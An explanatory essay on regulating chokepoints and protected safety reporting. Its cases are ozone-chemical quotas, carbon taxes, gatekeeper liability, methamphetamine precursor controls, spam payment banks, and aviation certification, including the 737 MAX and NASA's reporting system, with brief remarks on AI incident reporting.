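# Regulating chokepoints and sharing safety information: from aviation and nuclear power to AI

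## Why regulators aim at chokepoints, and why they also need shared information

Regulators who want to limit a harmful activity can police everyone who takes part in it or only the few suppliers on whom the rest depend. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this choice in 1987, when it had to carry out the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons. Many thousands of small firms used these chemicals, in products from refrigerators to computers, but "probably no more than 15 to 20" companies made or imported them. EPA (1987) therefore proposed to divide the permitted quantity among those companies, let them trade their shares, and rely on rising prices to push users towards substitutes.

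*Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), from the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition agency, reports EPA's estimates of the administrative costs to firms. Prescribing engineering controls plant by plant would cost them $227 million at the start and $122 million a year afterwards. Schemes that restricted or priced supply would cost them between $1.0 million and $1.9 million at the start, and at most $23.6 million a year. Part of that gap comes from using prices instead of engineering instructions, so it overstates the savings from regulating a small number of companies. EPA later used the same design for HCFCs, a related group of ozone-depleting chemicals, giving allowances to producers and importers.

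A chokepoint is a point that most of an activity must pass through and that few parties control, so one rule there has a large effect. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), designing a US carbon tax, compared about 146 oil refineries with 247 million registered motor vehicles and proposed taxing the refineries. The chokepoint in natural gas was less obvious. There were almost 450,000 wells, but the 500 largest operators accounted for more than 93% of production. Together with 1,438 coal mines, these refineries and operators made up about 2,100 taxpayers, enough to cover most of the fossil fuel produced or refined in the country at a time when fossil fuels caused about 80% of US emissions. A later count by the Niskanen Center puts the number of sites closer to 1,200.

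Carbon is unusually easy to tax at the source because a tonne of coal emits the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it. A tax collector at the mine can measure the harm without knowing anything about the customer. With most other supplies, such as chemicals or computer chips, the buyer may be harmless or dangerous, and the supplier has to work out which. Legislators also don't always choose the cheapest point to regulate. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, every existing carbon pricing scheme applied further down the chain, to power plants and large industrial users. They suspected the reason was political. Governments may have wanted to spare road transport, which already paid high fuel taxes, or to win over opponents with free permits.

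### When a gatekeeper is worth using

A supplier that must judge its customers becomes a gatekeeper, a party that can prevent others' misconduct by withholding something they need, such as supplies, a service or an approval. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman gave the idea its standard form in *Gatekeepers* (1986), where he asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit the misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but could stop it by refusing to cooperate. His leading examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

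Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers themselves deters it.
2. Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers they could turn to.
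4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

The first condition matters because the state could instead punish offenders directly. It could deter them cheaply by catching a few and imposing enormous fines if offenders could pay. Many cannot, as Huang explains in a University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers, so the state has to catch more of them, which is expensive. An auditor who reads a company's accounts before it sells shares sees a fraud earlier than any prosecutor could. The second condition matters because the auditor also has a reputation to protect. If the market already makes gatekeepers careful enough, a new legal duty adds cost with little benefit.

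The third condition is the hardest to meet, because wrongdoers turned away by one firm can try another. Huang describes two banks that both screen customers for money laundering at a sensible level. Either bank gains by screening a little harder, because the launderers then go to its competitor, which has to tighten its own screening in response. Both end up spending more than the problem warrants, and honest customers pay for it too. Some banks have left Caribbean countries altogether, and ordinary people there have lost access to banking as a result. Kraakman counted such harm to innocent third parties as a separate item in his assessment.

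The cost also depends on what the gatekeeper is legally required to do. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who turn away customers who fail a simple test, and from chaperones, who know a client well enough to supervise it continuously. A bouncer can cheaply check a name against a list, but judging whether a customer's project is dangerous takes a chaperone. Huang adds that if the state raises penalties on wrongdoers but catches fewer of them, gatekeepers whose job is to block misconduct may put in less effort, since fewer of their own failures come to light.

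All this makes the case for any particular gatekeeper harder to prove than the refinery example suggests. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeepers should be liable only where this deters wrongdoing at lower cost than acting against the guilty people and firms, and warns that the many conditions for this are hard to establish. The essay still supports a proposal for a new form of gatekeeper liability, and suggests extending it to give gatekeepers a reason to collaborate.

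### How much a chokepoint prevents

A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how these conditions interact:

share of harm prevented = c × d × (1 − s)

Here c is the share of the activity that passes through the chokepoint, d is the share of harmful traffic there that the control stops, and s is the share of the stopped traffic that reroutes through another supplier, country or method.

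Suppose 95% of an activity passes through a chokepoint (c = 0.95), and the gatekeeper stops 90% of the harmful part (d = 0.9). If a tenth of what it stops finds another way (s = 0.1), the control prevents 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77% of the harm. If seven-tenths finds another way (s = 0.7), it prevents 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 26%. Better screening hardly helps in the second case. A perfect gatekeeper (d = 1) would raise the figure only to 28.5%, whereas halving the rerouting (s = 0.35) would raise it to about 56%.

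A regulator who counts refused orders or blocked accounts is measuring d, and can report success while most of the harm continues. Kraakman's third condition largely requires s to be small. Regulators can keep s small by covering likely substitutes before anyone needs them. EPA defended the treaty's controls on CFC-114 and CFC-115, which companies made in minor quantities at the time, by arguing that users could otherwise have switched to them from the other CFCs.

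The formula treats rerouted activity as just as harmful as before, but rerouting may slow wrongdoers down and cost them money, or may take them somewhere much harder to watch. It also holds s constant, although people learn new routes.

### What a statute does poorly

Regulators who control the right point still need to know what to control. A legislature sets definitions and thresholds on one date, but practice keeps changing. Metcalf and Weisbach faced this problem with the rate of a carbon tax, because new evidence about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions arrives all the time. They suggested either letting an expert agency set the rate or writing a schedule that rises or falls so steeply that Congress has to revisit it. They thought delay was fairly harmless for carbon, because a power plant may last fifty years and its designers would care little whether the rate changed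 every year or every five. In a field where methods change within months, the same delay could leave a rule that addresses outdated dangers.

Regulators also learn of problems late because firms see them first. A gatekeeper's position lets it notice misconduct before the state does, and Huang points out that it can use this information advantage to escape enforcement.

Penalties discourage firms from disclosing safety problems. Often nobody outside a firm knows about a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A firm that reports one risks a fine, a lawsuit and embarrassment in front of competitors, while most of the benefit goes to other firms, which learn to avoid the same mistake. A firm that stays quiet risks almost nothing. Raising the fine for unsafe conduct may make firms more careful, but it also gives them more reason to keep quiet about whatever the regulator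 could not have found unaided.

A duty to report does not fully solve the problem, because every such duty needs a threshold for what must be reported. Suppose five firms use the same kind of safety valve, and at each firm the valve sticks once in a year and an operator catches it in time. No one is hurt, so no firm has to report the event, and each assumes it was chance. Someone who knew about all five events would suspect the valve. Lowering the threshold to cover every such event would overwhelm the authority with reports, and each firm would still decide how candidly to describe its own mistake.

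A protected channel directly reduces the incentive to stay silent. The firm or employee reports to a body that does not punish, and that often removes names before passing anything on. Analysts compare the report with others and warn everyone who runs the same risk. A safe harbour, a legal promise that those who report under set conditions will not be penalised for doing so, removes much of that incentive. Aviation has long run channels of this kind.

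The idea has support in artificial intelligence, but little evidence so far. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, liability or competitive harm, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory ones. Its members have an interest in that conclusion because they would bear the burden of any mandatory system. That interest doesn't make the reasoning about incentives wrong, but it is still unclear how many near misses AI companies would report through a protected channel.

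The protected channel needs law behind it. Only the state can promise not to prosecute, and competitors need to know that exchanging information does not break antitrust law. Voluntary bodies also tend to attract firms that already take safety seriously, and a firm that stays out can ignore their warnings unless some authority can fine it or withdraw its licence. The protection also needs limits that a court can enforce, because if it covered deliberate violations, a firm could break a rule and escape punishment by reporting itself.

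### Sharing, reporting and response

People often confuse information sharing with incident reporting, which leads to bad design. Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of knowledge about failures, threats and remedies, usually through a body that firms join for that purpose. Incident reporting means notifying an authority of an event that meets a defined threshold, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it. The table follows the Frontier Model Forum's comparison.

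| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | From the firm to an authority | Varies with the incident |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Oversight of the industry's safety and security | Containment and repair |
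| Parties | Firms, researchers, government | The firm and its regulator | The firm's own teams, affected parties, outside help where needed |

Mixing these up causes predictable problems. If telling other firms about a weakness automatically triggers a duty to report it, lawyers will advise firms to share less. If a reporting deadline is short and the form demands a root cause, firms will submit guesses. And if a government collects reports without hiring anyone to act on them, the reports will be of little use during an emergency.

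### Two standing worries

Critics of chokepoint controls worry most that the activity will move elsewhere. Sometimes it moves through prices, even when no one is trying to evade the control. Weisbach and Kortum (2023) describe how a tax on emissions from domestic production reduces demand for fossil fuel, which lowers the world price of energy and leads foreigners to use more. A matching tax at the border does not change this. A tax on domestic extraction raises the world price instead, which should discourage foreign use, though it presumably also encourages foreign producers to extract more. The simple model misses this kind of leakage because the extra foreign use never passed through the controlled point.

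A control is also less effective when it covers too few countries. Using a simplified atmospheric model, EPA projected that by 2075 the world would lose 39.9% of its ozone with no controls and 20.4% if the United States alone halved its CFCs. If most other countries joined in the cut, the projected loss fell to 3.2%. The treaty's negotiators foresaw the problem and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

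Technology can remove a chokepoint altogether. Zittrain traced how copyright holders pursued the companies behind online file-sharing until newer software let users exchange files with no central service to sue. The US Supreme Court ruled against one such company, Grokster, in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread or use of that kind of software. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to the people who write software, a much less comfortable target for regulation.

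The other worry is capture, in which regulated firms come to steer the regulation. The economist George Stigler argued that regulation serves the self-interest of regulated firms as well as the public's welfare, and ProMarket (2022) cites Facebook's requests for regulation as a present-day reason to take him seriously. Chokepoints invite capture because they give a few companies something valuable. EPA officials estimated that CFC makers could earn an extra $7.2 billion as quotas raised prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*, and worried that the makers would stall to prolong the gain. The FTC staff expected companies to spend money lobbying for larger quotas, and warned that holders of many permits might hoard them to keep prices high. The staff recommended auctioning the permits so that the public would collect the windfall.

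Compliance costs can have a similar effect without any lobbying. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent* points to fixed costs that a large company can easily afford but that may put a small entrant out of business. A gatekeeper also gains power over its customers. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes large firms that must inspect and discipline their business partners as a promising tool for regulators short of staff, but also as a possible source of unaccountable authority. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) raises the same concern about private companies that control what people can read and write online, because these companies have no general duty to serve the public.

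Information-sharing bodies are also open to industry influence, though less visibly. Their staff have a reason not to offend members, who can stop supplying information. The experts who understand a new technology often work for the companies selling it, so regulators cannot simply exclude those companies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that firms with a duty to report incidents help define what counts as an incident. These firms probably know best which events give useful warning, but they also gain the most from a narrow definition.

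## Drug precursors and spam payments: two measured tests of a chokepoint

Researchers can rarely measure how fast an illegal activity gets around enforcement, because the people involved hide it. Two cases are better documented than most. When US authorities disrupted the supply of chemicals for making methamphetamine, hospital and police data showed how the drug market responded. When brand owners and card networks targeted the bank accounts of shops advertised by spam email, computer scientists were already buying from those shops and recording which banks received the payments.

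### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

Methamphetamine is a stimulant that a small laboratory can make, but most recipes need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. Making these two precursors takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so production is concentrated. The other ingredients have many substitutes. According to *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control 1990s*, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked foreign governments in the 1990s to help keep the precursors from traffickers, and shut down US chemical companies that knowingly sold precursors to traffickers in bulk.

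In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the disruption that followed in mid-1995. According to Pollack's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, they used data from California to compare prices, purity, hospital admissions and arrests before and after the disruption. The design depends on timing. The cut was sudden, unexpected and very large, so it is a good candidate to explain a sharp break in several measures at once.

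| Measure | Change after the action | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their earlier level within 18 months |
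| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that this was quite possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They credited the concentrated market in precursors and doubted that anyone could repeat this success with cocaine or heroin. They were also disappointed that the benefits were temporary.

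If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back in a straight line over eighteen months, the action would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a real benefit, but a modest one for anyone who hoped to end the problem. The price recovered much sooner than the other measures, so an official watching only street prices might have judged the action a failure by the end of 1995, when hospitals were probably still seeing fewer patients. The fall in methamphetamine arrests doesn't show that users committed fewer other crimes, since police had less of the drug to find.

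Two of the same economists later co-wrote *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), which notes that a study of one big shock has a weakness because it relies mostly on change over time. If something else altered the drug market in 1996, the recovery would partly reflect that.

They also think the 1995 shock and a heroin shortage in Australia were probably the largest and most abrupt cuts in drug supply in any developed country for 40 years, which makes them poor guides to ordinary enforcement. The cause of the Australian shortage is disputed. Dobkin and colleagues attribute it to the Taliban's suppression of poppy growing. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* attributes it partly to police, but only because a few centralised networks imported large quantities into a small market on an isolated continent.

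### Later controls and the move to Mexico

Congress had regulated these precursors since 1988, but each law left a loophole. The 1988 act covered bulk powder but not processed forms such as tablets. A 1993 act restricted over-the-counter ephedrine products. Acts of 1996 and 2000 limited larger sales of products containing either chemical but exempted blister packs. Dobkin and colleagues report that producers switched each time to sources that were still unregulated, and that many US labs ended up using ordinary cold medicine.

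Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted those medicines too. They capped how much a customer could buy and moved the packets behind the counter, and most required identification. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with states that did not, a stronger design than comparing before and after a single event. They estimate that the laws cut the number of labs police discovered by 36%. The true fall may have been larger, because some police forces used the shops' buyer logbooks to find labs they would otherwise have missed. Production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter.

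Users seem to have noticed little change. The estimated change in price was less than $3 a gram in either direction, against an average of $49. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all, and the researchers found no fall in positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients. This is largely because c, the share of supply passing through the controlled point, was low. The DEA estimated that domestic labs with a capacity of less than 10 pounds per batch supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. Cutting that share by a quarter removes less than a tenth of the total supply, even before anyone finds another source, and imports from Mexico were growing.

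The laws still did some good. Labs can catch fire and leave toxic waste, so closing them protects the neighbours even if nobody stops using the drug. Similarly, Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that stricter laws requiring a prescription for cold medicines reduced the number of small labs but had no detectable effect on prices. D'Este is more positive, arguing that the restrictions on cold medicines curbed both heavy drug use and related crime.

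By 2019 foreign suppliers had largely replaced the domestic labs. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019) put US lab seizures at their lowest level in 15 years and traced most of the country's methamphetamine to Mexico, where producers made it on an industrial scale, more cheaply and to a higher quality. According to DEA's *Methamphetamine Seizures Continue to Climb in the Midwest* (2019), agents across five Midwestern states made only eight seizures of 11 pounds or more in 2005. In 2019, agents in Minnesota took 250 pounds in one raid. Midgette and Reuter (2024) describe the drug as cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s.

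The precursor laws can't explain all of that, but they did weaken the small domestic producers and left the market to bigger ones. Something similar may have happened in the Czech Republic, where production was also small-scale. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that the market was not clearly suppressed after precursor controls, and that organised crime and foreign groups played a growing role.

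The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) finds that few suppliers provide the precursors that enter Mexico for making fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. China accounted for the largest share of shipments from suppliers the report deemed high-risk. US agencies cannot close a Chinese company as they closed American ones, so concentrated supply gives them less control than it did when the suppliers were American.

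### Tracing spam from the email to the bank

In 2010 most spammers were advertisers who sent customers to somebody else's online shop and earned a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale. The organisation behind the shops, called an affiliate programme, supplied the web pages, took the payment and arranged delivery. Most commercial anti-spam products tried to block the emails. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) instead looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace.

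The researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, partly from anti-spam companies and partly from copies of spam-sending software run under controlled conditions. Their software then visited the advertised sites, recorded who had registered each domain name and who hosted the servers, and grouped pages with very similar code. This let them assign shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software to 45 affiliate programmes. Finally, they attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 reached card authorisation, and used their card issuer's records to identify the sellers' banks.

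The chain behind one order ran through six countries. The email came from a network of hijacked computers and linked to a domain from a Russian registrar. A machine in China directed the customer to a server in Brazil, and the payment page ran in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

Spammers could easily replace their registrars and hosting, although a simple count made several of these links look like chokepoints. One Russian registrar, NauNet, accounted for almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers had hundreds of other registrars to choose from and could buy new domains in bulk for under a dollar each. Suspending all of NauNet's spam domains would therefore have stopped a lot of spam, but only briefly. Thousands of companies offered hosting, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers for between $5 and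 $200 per thousand, depending on where the machines were.

Payment was much harder to replace. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of spam-advertised goods. The shops needed Visa or Mastercard to reach Western customers, and few banks would knowingly accept such risky clients. Even through a middleman, the researchers found no one offering a working account in less than five days. The 95% figure should be read with some care because it is based on spam rather than sales, covers only three kinds of goods, and depends on the assumption that all shops in a programme used the same bank. The researchers' purchases supported that assumption, with two exceptions.

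The researchers kept buying for four more months and found only one new bank. That was encouraging, but hardly anyone had yet made a concerted effort to cut the shops off.

### What happened when brands complained

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and raised its fines. Brand owners had also agreed a faster complaints process with the card networks. A brand owner made a test purchase and sent the evidence to the network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes over two years and made 429 successful orders. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, so they could see what each programme did after a complaint.

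Accounts named in a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows what happened to the next purchase from the same programme after an account went out of use.

| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, pharmacies (32) | Complaint, software (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
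| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

Complaints mostly drove programmes to another bank. Among pharmacies, they did not raise the share of accounts after which buying became impossible. A complainant spent only a few tens of dollars on a test purchase, but the move was still expensive for the programme. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months, and a programme that lost its account would probably forfeit that money, often more than $1 million.

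Sellers of pirated software did worse than these small numbers suggest. A major software company complained about all the programmes and then about each new account they opened, until even banks that specialised in risky clients had no reason to take them. One participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the programmes selling such software had closed. An unrelated banking crisis may have helped the campaign, because it hit a Latvian bank that handled part of this trade at about the same time. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the company's products and selling other brands' software, since only a brand's owner could complain.

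Pharmacies had more ways to adapt. Their trade was larger and more profitable, and the complaints about them were less comprehensive. To keep out undercover buyers, some started asking new customers for photo identification or a prescription. This also drove away genuine customers, and one advertiser said that only about 10% of orders still went through. Others disguised what they sold. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 about 70% carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. Over the two years the researchers' orders passed through 30 banks, compared with 13 in the first study, though they also placed many more orders.

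Hardly anyone managed without cards. Some programmes tried PayPal or Bitcoin, by all accounts without success.

### How long a replacement takes

In the c × d × (1 − s) model, the result for the 1995 action was about 0.5 at first, if hospital admissions are a fair measure of harm. It fell towards zero within eighteen months as s, the rerouted share, approached 1. For spam, c was about 0.95. After 28 of the 32 complaints about pharmacy accounts, the programme had a working account at the next successful purchase, so s was about 0.88. For software, the figure was 10 out of 16, or about 0.63. Even if complaints had closed every account (d = 1), the result would be only about 0.12 for pharmacies and 0.36 for software. These figures are crude because they are based on accounts instead of sales and leave out the weeks a shop spends without a bank.

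Those weeks matter if someone keeps closing accounts. Suppose a seller needs r days to find a replacement, and each replacement works for w days before someone closes it. The seller is out of business for r / (r + w) of the time. With three weeks to find a bank and 30 days before the next closure, that is 21/51, or about 41%. A spammer who can replace a domain in an hour and keep it for a day is out of business for only 1/25 of the time, or 4%. If no one closes the replacement, the share falls towards zero over time, even if the first closure did a lot of damage.

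Several things made r long for the spam shops. A new bank had to examine them before opening an account, and it risked fines from the card networks if it accepted them. The shops also lost money with every move. Google (2015), which had helped to fund the 2011 study, judged its own campaign against fake accounts by the same kind of cost, and reported that the campaign had raised the accounts' black-market price by 30–40%. Methamphetamine producers had an easier task. Factories already made ephedrine for the medicine trade, so producers did not have to spend years building one. They only had to find another distributor or a product that the law did not cover.

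The two campaigns also differed in how quickly they could act. The software company could identify a new bank account with one purchase and have it closed within weeks. Congress took three to five years to pass each new precursor law, while the drug market recovered from its largest shock within eighteen months.

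## Aviation: aircraft certification and protected reporting

An airline can't carry passengers on an airliner that the authorities refuse to approve, because no major country will allow it. Methamphetamine producers and spam shops had more options. When they lost a supplier or a bank, they found another. In the c × d × (1 − s) model, aviation has a c close to 1 and an s close to 0, so the result depends almost entirely on d, the share of dangerous designs and practices that the control catches. It therefore matters who does the checking and how they learn about what they missed the first time.

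### One approval for every copy

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designed in the United States. A manufacturer with a new design applies for a type certificate, a formal finding that the design meets the FAA's safety standards. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on how to show compliance with each standard, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight, and someone with FAA authority accepts or rejects the evidence. A separate production certificate covers the factory's ability to build accurate copies. Every aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, but for that an inspector mainly checks that the aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly, without reviewing the design again.

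This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the original review affects every copy. The FAA corrects such mistakes with airworthiness directives. When it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design, it can order all their operators to inspect, repair or change something by a set date. It normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, but in an emergency the order takes effect as soon as operators receive it. Each flight that doesn't comply with a directive is a separate violation of the law.

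In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft of that model until their operators had inspected them. By comparison, the software company in the spam case had to get its opponents' bank accounts closed one at a time.

Other countries usually accept the type certificate issued by the manufacturer's home authority after a lighter review of their own. An airline in Jakarta or Addis Ababa that flies US-built aircraft therefore relies largely on work that the FAA did or delegated.

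### The 737 MAX

Manufacturers can amend an existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one. The FAA issued the original 737's certificate in 1967 and approved the MAX as an amendment to it in March 2017. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the new model close to the old ones, because airlines could then move their pilots to it with little training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

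The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to work out why.

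Boeing did much of the checking itself. US law has long allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to private individuals and companies, and Boeing had run an authorised unit to do this work since 2009. About 1,500 Boeing employees could make findings on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The FAA delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to this unit, and eventually also the approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

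The FAA had serious reasons to delegate. It told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any outsider could. But they worked for Boeing, and their findings could delay its schedule. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

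Several facts about MCAS never reached the FAA staff who needed them:

- The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not.
- Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed while its training officials still believed that the system worked only in rare high-speed conditions.
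- In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a response within four seconds. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that some of the delegated employees knew of the session and that none had told the FAA.
- Boeing learned in 2017 that a warning of disagreement between the two angle sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It told the FAA only after the first crash.

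An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019 and concluded that the FAA had received a good deal of information about MCAS from Boeing, but in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. No one at the agency had combined the fragments. A jury later acquitted the Boeing pilot whom prosecutors had charged with deceiving the FAA. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

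Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators three days to add instructions to the flight manual. The directive did not mention MCAS. In December the agency's analysts estimated that without a permanent fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA kept the aircraft flying while Boeing revised the software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, and many other countries followed before the FAA did on March 13.

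So the FAA could have grounded the fleet with a single order, and by December it had a strong reason to. It approved the design because it lacked information, but that does not explain why it let the MAX keep flying. Officials who expect a fix within months have to weigh an alarming long-run estimate against the certain cost of grounding almost 400 aircraft, and they may also be reluctant to admit that the original approval was wrong.

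Congress kept delegation but narrowed it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can operate flight controls without the pilot's input, and sets civil penalties for knowingly withholding it. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. The FAA must also approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign advisers whom those employees can contact directly. The act forbids managers to interfere with these employees, protects whistleblowers at manufacturers, and requires manufacturers to set up formal systems for finding and managing risks.

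It is less clear whether this has worked at Boeing. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them. The FAA had already taken back some of the work. Its own inspectors issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX from late 2019 until September 2025, when the agency let Boeing resume issuing some of them, in alternate weeks.

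### Learning from crashes without assigning blame

Certification can't anticipate every danger, and for most of aviation's history the main way to discover a hidden one was to investigate a crash. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty under which countries set common rules for civil aviation, requires countries to investigate serious accidents to foreign aircraft on their territory. Annex 13 to the convention limits the purpose of these investigations to preventing further accidents, and leaves blame and liability to the courts. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, recommends this principle for AI in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (The Straits Times, 2026). The article followed a Singaporean minister's suggestion that AI may need a regime like aviation's.

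In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. It has been independent of the FAA and the Transportation Department since 1975, so it can criticise both, and US law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. It can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to adopt them.

These investigations are thorough, but they start after people have died. One of them showed how little the industry learned from near misses.

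### TWA Flight 514 and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before they reached the part of the approach where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

The NTSB found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

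The FAA agreed to pay for a reporting programme but not to run it. It recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). NASA had expertise in how people make errors in cockpits and no power to punish anyone. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on April 15, 1976.

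Anyone involved in a flight can submit a report. A NASA analyst reads it, may contact the reporter with questions, and then removes anything that would identify them. NASA date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing. If the report points to a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. Edited reports go into a public database and a monthly newsletter.

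Under an FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the agency may not use a report submitted to NASA, or anything it learns from one, in enforcement action. Reports of accidents and criminal offences are not protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

The FAA may still discover the violation in some other way, perhaps from radar or a controller. It can then record a finding against the pilot, but under its published policy it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

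1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

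These limits largely stop people from using a report to escape punishment for a deliberate violation. A careless pilot can avoid a suspension once, but must then go five years without another finding of a violation before the waiver is available again. A person may file any number of reports.

By April 2026, NASA was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. It received fewer in February 2026, when 8,846 came in. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA issued 36 alerts that month. Since the system began, it has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

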